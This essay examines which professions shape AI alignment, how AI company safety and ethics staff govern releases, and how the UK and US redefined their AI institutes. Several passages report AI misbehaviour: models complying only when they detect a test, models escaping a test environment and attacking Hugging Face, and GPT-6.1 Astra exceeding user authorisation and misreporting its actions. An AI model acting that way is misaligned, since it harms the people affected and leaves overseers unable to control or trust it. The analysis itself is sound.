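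Hernandez Delgado (2025) gives a more serious reply in *The Law-Following AI Framework* and thinks the legal half of the plan is workable. Spanish law, for example, already lets authorities sue or fine investment funds that are not legal persons. The hard part is getting a model to hold to any constraint, whether from law or ethics. A model might obey the law when it detects a test and break it later, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". A model that follows the letter of the law will also find loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the argument about values.

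O'Keefe and colleagues concede that present training methods give no strong guarantee that a model will obey the law. The same problem applies equally to every other target, so it is no reason to prefer moral values to law. It does affect who gets the work, because machine learning researchers still have to make the model obey the rules that lawyers specify.

Lawyers have also raised objections to law-following AI. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records several from a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge in August 2025. People tolerate some laws, such as traffic laws, partly because they are not perfectly enforced, and an agent that never broke a rule would come close to perfect enforcement. An agent trying to prevent crime might also learn from its training that men commit more violent crime and refuse a man something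 it would do for a woman, which could itself be an offence.

### Economics: the incomplete contract

Nobody can write a complete contract, one that specifies what each side must do in every circumstance. For example, a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if there is a hurricane or the peas are rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the reward engineers give an AI system is incomplete in the same way, because engineers can't foresee everything and some of what they care about is too hard to measure. They argue that errors in the reward are therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them as economists plan for gaps in contracts.

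Their main illustration is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on moving boxes. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention it either. She expects that if she broke it, she would have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. Law and custom add what lawyers call implied terms to her contract. These terms depend on the situation. If the boxes held medical equipment that injured people urgently needed, she might be right to let the vase break, so a rule against breaking things would not be enough.

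One remedy comes from the economics of incentives. When an employer can measure only part of a job, it may be better to reward that part less. Schools often pay teachers a fixed salary because paying by test scores would encourage them to drill pupils for tests and neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, the designers of a self-driving car can easily reward speed but can only roughly reward courtesy to other drivers, so they may get a car that drives better by rewarding speed less. The other remedy, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield care about more, is to build machines that can consult norms outside their reward, as the person with the boxes does.

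They discuss an obvious weakness in the comparison. A worker has interests of her own, so her employer has to give her a reason to do the job well, while a machine has only the objective its designers gave it. But if that objective differs from what the designers really want, the machine and its designers are still in conflict. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) takes the economic view further and gives asymmetric information, where one party knows something the other does not, as the real cause of value-alignment problems.

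Alignment researchers had little reason to resist this reduction. Hadfield-Menell was one of them, and both he and Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The reduction also took no work away from anyone, because building a machine that can read social norms is a machine learning project. Language models have since learned much of the necessary common sense from human writing.

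### Social choice: human feedback as an election

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists all work on it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback has to do this too, because it fits a single reward model to many raters' choices. When the raters disagree, the training procedure works as a voting rule, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

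A small example shows what can go wrong. Someone asks a chatbot whether to lend money to his brother. Answer A is yes, with a written agreement; answer B is no; answer C lists the arguments and leaves the decision to him. Three raters rank the answers like this:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

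Two of three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a loop called a Condorcet cycle.

A reward model cannot represent this cycle of preferences, because it gives each answer one score. Under the usual formula, a two-in-three chance of preferring A to B requires A to score about 0.69 more than B. The same chance of preferring B to C requires B to score 0.69 more than C. A then scores about 1.39 more than C, so the model predicts that 80 per cent of people prefer A to C, when only one rater in three does. If developers compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. Training then favours none of them, and the chatbot keeps whatever preference it had before the raters were asked.

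Adding more raters would not remove the difficulty. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow set out modest conditions for combining people's rankings of three or more options. The method should accept any set of rankings and produce a consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, so should the group. The group's choice between A and B should depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that any method meeting all these conditions makes one person a dictator. Designers who don't want a dictator therefore have to give up at least one condition, and which one they give up can decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues describe 23 voters whose rankings of three options produce a different winner under each of three well-known voting rules.

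*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies the rules that developers already use. Under ideal conditions, standard reward learning ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours answers that nobody minds much, and critics say it rewards blandness. Developers of many prominent systems use a cruder method, recording only which answer the majority preferred, so a split of 51 to 49 is recorded the same way as one of 99 to 1.

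A better option is to ask each rater for two comparisons instead of one, which under some assumptions reveals how opinion is divided. Developers can also train a model to vary its answers when the majority has no consistent favourite. In the example, the chatbot would give each of A, B and C a third of the time.

Most alignment work has treated disagreement among raters as random error around a shared judgment. This approximation is reasonable, and has worked well, for tasks where people largely agree. Halpern and colleagues also accept that classical voting theory does not fit language models neatly. An election has a short list of candidates, while a model can produce any number of answers, and raters see very few of them. The reward model has to estimate the rest, and in some cases it can score one answer below another even though every rater preferred the first. A voting theorist would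 also need machine learning to fix this.

### Philosophy: which values, and who decides

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel divided alignment into a technical question, how to get values into a machine, and a normative question, which values to put there. He also distinguished the modest aim of keeping AI within some plausible set of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from the ambitious aim of finding the best values for the whole of society. A system might achieve the modest aim and still be far from what people would want on reflection.

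This turns part of alignment into the standard political philosophy problem of how people who disagree about morality can live under common rules. Gabriel wanted fair principles that such people could all accept, and did not think anyone had to discover the true morality first. One device he considered is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose rules without knowing what position they will have in society. In the case of the hiring model, someone who didn't know whether she would be the employer or an applicant would be unlikely to let the employer order discrimination.

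*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, challenges the way researchers describe values. Much of the field assumes that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves as far as possible, or the combined preferences if it serves many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to judge a system by the standards of its social role, and want the people it affects to negotiate those standards. For example, a man who shows a chatbot his business plan may prefer to hear that it is brilliant. A system that satisfies that preference will flatter him, but a good adviser would point out that he has forgotten to include rent.

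Preferences also change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while using an AI system. A system can therefore score well on a measure of satisfied preferences by changing what its users want, and the measure would not detect the change.

Alignment researchers have largely accepted Gabriel's distinction. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observed that most technical discussion still concerned one person and one machine, where the question of whose values to use hardly comes up. A later review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), found that the field still concentrated on technical work. It adds that the distinction helps keep research papers short but hides how the two questions affect each other. For example, an engineer who fits one score to the three raters' answers has already decided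 how to treat their disagreement, probably without thinking of it as an ethical choice.

Philosophers won the argument that alignment raises a normative question, but this did not give them the right to answer it. Distinguishing the normative question from the technical one may even have made it easier for engineers to set aside, although Gabriel had argued that the two were connected.

### Safety engineering: a word that already had a meaning

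Safety engineers, by contrast, complain that AI researchers took the name of an existing discipline and ignored its methods. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), by Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues, traces safety engineering to the Second World War, when military operators realised that many accidents came from avoidable design flaws. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in 2023 that AI researchers had come to use "safety" to mean that a system does what people intend. In engineering, a system can do what its designers intended and still be unsafe.

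Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon, in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), treat safety as a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and surroundings, so nobody can establish it by examining a model alone. They use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. According to *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), engineers already use it in aviation, defence and nuclear power. The analyst starts from the harm and works backwards. For the hiring model, the analysis might go like this:

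1. The loss to prevent is that qualified women miss out on jobs because of their sex.
2. The hazard is a ranking that places them below equally qualified men.
3. The safety constraint is that the ranking must not depend on an applicant's sex.
4. The controllers are whoever can enforce that constraint. A recruiter reviews the ranking, but she may see only the top ten names and never learn who is missing. Her employer could tell her to check further, but the employer gave the order to discriminate. The analyst therefore has to look for a controller outside the company, such as a regulator.

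The engineers then change the design and repeat the analysis. This method catches a failure that most technical definitions of alignment missed, because the engineers start from the woman's loss and don't consider whether the model did what somebody wanted.

However, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes the method as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and proposes using language models to help with it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon raise the deeper difficulty that the analyst's first step, listing the losses to be prevented, can restart the argument about values. Everybody agrees that an aeroplane should not crash, but there is no such agreement about much of what a chatbot might do.

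Alignment researchers can also reply, as they did to the ethicists, that a model, unlike a brake, might behave well only while it is being inspected. The hazard analysis can include a deceptive model, but someone still has to find out whether the model is deceptive. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan divides the work in roughly this way, leaving only mistakes to ordinary safety engineering.

### Which claims changed practice

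Law has the most evidence of influence, at least in written rules. In 2025 OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, included an instruction to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models, written in 2023, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. California's law on frontier AI and New York's similar act both cover the risk that a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

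Little of this results from the academic work. The company rules predate *Law-Following AI*, and developers had their own reasons for keeping their products away from crime. Anthropic's revised constitution no longer incorporates the legal texts. O'Keefe and colleagues also asked for much more than a line in a rulebook, and Kolt and colleagues found in 2026 that developers still do not generally design AI systems to comply with the law. Researchers have built some tests of legal compliance, but several cover only narrow areas such as European data protection. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls legal alignment "an emerging field of research", which seems about right. Lawyers may gain more from auditing developers than from instructing models.

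AI companies now employ a few philosophers to help write the rules their models follow. Those rules have become longer and more detailed, and a document that describes how a good assistant behaves is closer to Zhi-Xuan's standards for a role than to a tally of preferences. But the companies still write these documents largely by themselves, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted everyone affected to negotiate them. Technical practice has changed less. *Constructive Alignment* still describes much of the safety literature in 2026 as aiming to infer preferences and then satisfy them.

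Social choice theorists have changed research more than products. They have shown which voting rules are built into the standard methods, and one of the 2026 survey's six authors works at Google Research. A few developers have tried asking the public to help choose a model's principles. But according to the survey, many deployed systems still discard the disagreement among raters, so the theorists have gained little control over the problem.

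Safety engineers have influenced AI mainly where it runs physical machines. For instance, researchers have applied hazard analysis to an automatic emergency braking system that uses machine learning. For language models, the discipline's main contribution is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring companies to produce one for legal compliance. Alignment researchers can write safety cases themselves, so the method can spread without creating jobs for safety engineers.

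Economists have the least control of these groups, although nearly everyone uses their vocabulary. O'Keefe and colleagues describe AI systems as agents and their users as principals. So do Kolt and colleagues, a group of seventeen that includes Hadfield, Gabriel and O'Keefe. The comparison with contracts now helps support the lawyers' claim.

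## Who decides inside AI companies

Lawyers, philosophers and safety engineers have made most of their claims in journals and at conferences. Whether a particular model goes on sale, and how it then behaves, depends on people inside a few companies. Some can delay a release and some write the rules a model follows, but many can only advise.

### Ethics staff who could only persuade

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) did fieldwork and interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at established technology companies or had made it a personal mission. All worked, or had worked, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a substantial presence in California. Most were team leaders or senior staff, and most had trained in computer science. *Owning Ethics* calls them "ethics owners" because, in corporate language, a project's owner is responsible for getting it done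 across the organisation.

The ethics owners had no settled place in the hierarchy. Legal, policy, research, content moderation and product design all did related work, and nobody was sure which executive an ethics owner should report to. Metcalf and colleagues also found that ethics owners worked within three common industry assumptions, namely that talented engineers can judge ethical questions for themselves, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market limits how far a company can pursue ethics. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money" but "can save you a lot of money".

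In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues looked more closely at what happened when such staff raised a problem. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, including four machine learning staff with no ethics role. Many others declined, often because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

Engineers were usually friendly to ethics workers, but product managers controlled the time and money, and senior managers set the launch dates. A former ethics worker said sometimes no vice-president would support the team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". A director whose work depended on automation had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said ethical issues rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias.

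Companies rewarded staff for numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics workers had no equally firm number. When they gave engineers tools for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80 or 85 per cent, and often nobody could tell them. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers depended on, with one intern having three bosses in three months.

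They therefore relied on persuasion. One of them avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Pressing harder was risky, and another left the company where he had started the ethics work because he expected that he would one day have to become a whistleblower and had no protection.

Both samples are small, and the people most afraid of their employers probably did not take part. The studies may also make ethics staff look weaker than they were, because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Still, in both studies ethics staff had a weak form of what Abbott calls advisory jurisdiction, because product teams could choose whether to ask for their advice.

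### Teams that managers could dissolve

Ethics workers had little protection when companies changed direction. In September 2022 Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people, who looked for possible harms in new products. Twitter laid off nearly all of its machine learning ethics team two months later, after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. According to the newsletter Platformer, a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with seven, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023 while it was rushing to add OpenAI's models to its products. Microsoft kept a separate office that wrote its rules for responsible AI, but lost the people who helped designers apply them.

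Alignment researchers seemed much better placed. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, partly by building an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

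Sutskever also sat on OpenAI's board. That November, he and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month.

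OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other groups. Its board set up a Safety and Security Committee, which gained the power to delay releases. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if it met the company's own risk thresholds.

A separate Preparedness team at OpenAI assessed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded this team at the end of July, weeks after its models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said that the company has separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The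 disagreement is only about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Either way, safety staff, who are better funded than the ethics workers, have been reorganised just as constantly.

### From test to release

The leading companies have since written down how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the decision has five steps:

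1. Staff test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold. One High threshold is giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.
3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or ask for stronger protections.
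4. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, makes the final decision.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board may reverse it.

The advisory group has no veto, and the framework states that it cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, normally for a year at a time, and can decide without it. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the group would not review the hiring model that ranks women lower.

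OpenAI can change the thresholds and safeguards too. In the 2025 version of its framework, the company said it would halt development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. By August 2026, a model called Astra was close to that level, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold and required stronger safeguards. It launched Astra that month. OpenAI had said publicly in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was finishing the rules for dangerous models while preparing to sell Astra.

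Anthropic has given more people a formal part in some decisions. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report breaches. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether to deploy it. In 2026 the company moved to publishing Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic can use these reports to warn that the whole industry's risk is unacceptably high, even if Anthropic itself decides to proceed.

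A company argues from marginal risk when it says its new model adds little danger because rivals already sell similar ones. If Anthropic relies on this argument even in part, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five people with no financial stake in the company, who can choose and remove a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. OpenAI can use marginal risk to justify weakening its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model without those safeguards, but it must announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

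Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a procedure for outside review of Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review that takes place before staff start using a model internally, and includes Claude's assessment of the report.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised, staff test whether a model is approaching a "critical capability level", such as the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack. If the model reaches one, they write a safety case, and Google can make the model generally available only after an internal governance body judges the case adequate. That version named three such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders.

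At all three companies, technical staff produce the evidence and executives or internal committees decide. OpenAI's and Anthropic's boards have the formal power to overrule management, but Altman's return in 2023 suggests that this power may be hard to use against a chief executive whom the staff support.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

These procedures faced a public test in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two more models, Sol and Luna, later. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected this model to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help.

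On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within what its users had authorised, and the other tested how it reported what it had done.

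The ethics workers of 2022 often had no answer when engineers asked what score they had to reach, but Jain could point to two tests and an earlier model that had done better on both. She also ran the safety organisation and could explain the decision in public.

The case is weaker evidence that safety staff can stop a release against the company's wishes. Under the 2025 framework, Altman or someone he designated made the final decision, so Jain's staff needed one of them to agree. It also helped that customers already had GPT-6 Astra and that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a bad product, so the staff could make the same kind of argument as the ethics worker who offered to help teams "make a better product".

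Safety concerns had interrupted work inside OpenAI before that. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions during limited internal use that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. After the Hugging Face attack, it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The new monitoring required about 20 per cent more computing.

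These pauses moved the decision to an earlier stage. A model can do harm while engineers are still testing it, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so a check just before release can come too late. On the day OpenAI confirmed the shelving, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If companies adopted that rule, safety staff would have a formal role in training, which research managers now mostly control. OpenAI presented full safety cases as a goal and was still working on the framework.

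### Who writes the model's rules

Philosophers' clearest role is writing the documents that describe how a model should behave. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the constitution that the company published in January 2026. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, wrote significant parts of it. Other contributors included Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of models; Jared Kaplan, a physicist and Anthropic co-founder; and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Anthropic also asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments.

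Machine learning researchers then have to train the model to behave as the text describes. Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training examples and to rank a model's possible answers. The people who design that process decide how much weight a sentence about honesty has against everything else in the training, so the philosopher who writes the sentence depends on them for its effect.

OpenAI's Model Spec came from people closer to its products and research. Joanne Jang, who led the model behaviour team, and John Schulman, a co-founder and machine learning researcher, helped write the first version in 2024. In September 2025 the company moved Jang's old team of about 14 people into the larger group that refines models after their initial training. It had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and changed parts of the Spec in response, though its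 staff chose which changes to accept.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style because it thought that more capable models needed to use judgment in cases the instructions didn't cover. Faithfulness is the foundation, but it applies only within firm boundaries set by OpenAI. For the hiring model, faithfulness to the employer conflicts with avoiding harm to the women, and those boundaries determine which comes first. Moral philosophers can contribute a lot to the discussion of such conflicts, but they have no special right to decide this one.

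Lawyers have a more secure position because the law now requires some of the documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The legal department runs the update process and decides which updates are necessary. The list of people who may propose changes includes the safety heads, the security chief, the compliance chief and the general counsel, but no ethicist or philosopher.

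Legal duties can change who does the work inside a company, as OpenAI's handling of manipulation shows. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework and left it to the Model Spec, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. This shifted work from the people who test for catastrophic risks to policy staff. The governance framework, written to meet legal requirements, includes "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, so the company again needs a way to assess it. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than tests beforehand.

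### How much control the safety staff have

The simplest reading of this record is that companies, rather than any profession, control the work. Executives appoint the advisers, approve changes to the frameworks, and can reject advice or reorganise the team that gives it. In Abbott's terms, safety staff are subordinate to managers and have an advisory role in the most important decisions.

That reading understates the staff's influence. Executives depend on them to identify problems with models. Altman could have released GPT-6.1 Astra, but his head of safety had already found it worse than the model it was meant to replace, and those results might have leaked. Safety researchers can also leave for a competitor, as Leike did, more easily than most of the ethics workers could. This gives them some bargaining power, although his departure did not save his team.

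Second, some alignment researchers are the executives. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who both co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", helped found Anthropic, and Amodei runs it. On 30 November 2026 he wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing all such models probably costs a company more than shelving one that has a good substitute. But Amodei could order the pause because he was chief executive, and an alignment researcher two levels below him could not have. He also answers to investors, the kind of commercial pressure Abbott expected professionals to face inside large organisations.

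Outside pressure may strengthen the safety staff's position, since six companies have promised the White House they will form internal safety teams by the end of 2026. A team created under a public commitment is harder to dissolve quietly, but it may still have no power to refuse a launch. None of the pauses at OpenAI or Anthropic shows safety staff blocking a release that the chief executive wanted. It would be harder for them to block a model that failed a safety test but worked better than anything else on sale and had a rival close behind it.

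## How governments defined the risks to be managed

Governments also must decide which harms count when they set up a testing institute or write an AI law, and that decision determines whom they hire. A body that checks whether AI could help people with weapons or cyberattacks needs chemists and security specialists, and if it also has to address discrimination by AI, it needs people who know equality law.

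Britain, the US federal government, the European Union and a group of American states define the AI risks to be managed in four different ways. Only the EU's definition clearly includes both a hiring model that ranks women lower on its employer's orders and an AI agent that escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did with Hugging Face in 2026.

### Britain's institute changes its name

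When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would study how people could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

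The new partners came from defence and policing. The institute was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and a new team would research criminal misuse with the Home Office. Alignment research remained part of the institute's work. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

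Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias as a subject. A ministerial statement ten days later, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), offered an explanation, saying that the team had always concentrated on security and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". That may describe most of the staff's work, but it isn't what Sunak had promised. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* noted that the institute's remit at the time also included wider effects on society.

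Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the newspaper he was "deeply concerned" and could not see who would now deal with bias. Kyle answered that his department handled bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition with about £400,000 to give away when it opened in 2023. The grants can pay for a few useful projects, but they don't replace a public laboratory that tests the leading models.

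There is a reasonable case for the narrower remit, though it is stronger for leaving out free speech than for leaving out discrimination. A small scientific body can't be good at everything, and ministers would have trouble defending one that ruled on which opinions a chatbot may express. But Parliament decided long ago that an employer may not reject women because of their sex, so an institute could measure whether a model rejects them for that reason without making new decisions about values.

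The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf objected for a different reason. Her *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) welcomed signs that the institute might examine military uses of AI but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The government announced the institute's new name in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The agreement was with another government unit, but a single department wanted both Anthropic's help with economic growth and its cooperation with testing.

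### Three names for the American institute

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute, a part of the Commerce Department set up under President Biden, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would test models under voluntary agreements and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also search foreign rivals' systems for backdoors and resist foreign rules that the US government considered burdensome.

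Alignment researchers have difficulty meeting a standard of "demonstrable" risk. A tester can show that a current model helps with a cyberattack, but nobody can yet show that a model three generations away will resist being switched off. That standard doesn't explain why the list omits bias, which is quite easy to demonstrate in hiring software. An auditor can submit the same application under a man's name and a woman's and compare the scores.

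The administration explained its opposition to such rules in an executive order that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It accuses states of making companies "embed ideological bias within models". Its example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which it says could force a model to give false results to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. This is a serious objection to some fairness rules. If two groups of borrowers repay at different rates, a rule that requires equal approval rates could make a lender's model less accurate. But the objection does not apply to the hiring model, because ranking a woman below an equally qualified man is itself a false result.

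Observers disagreed about how much the new name meant. Carvao (2025) called the change a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both were partly right, because the centre went on testing models for dangerous capabilities but also took on the job of promoting the industry whose models it tested.

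Since then the centre's staffing and budget have probably mattered more than its name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to suit the companies, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

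In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) had a draft bill that would have established the body in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. By November it was instead called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Super Intelligence

That last name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a term of art. Researchers, including MIRI's, use it for a hypothetical machine that is better than people at nearly everything. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order's stated reason was that today's systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

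However, the order gives the new term the old legal meaning. It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That includes both the most capable model and a bank's credit-scoring program. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, so the order by itself does not move work from one agency or profession to another.

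*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. Wiley expects any new definition to affect the laws behind federal standards and research funding. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most capable models, for example, researchers who study ordinary hiring software might no longer qualify for some grants.

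So far, the terminology is mostly inconsistent. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the twelve projects listed had "AI" in their names. This fits Abbott's ranking of the arenas by speed quite well. Officials can rename an institute quickly, while the statutory definition has not changed since Congress passed it.

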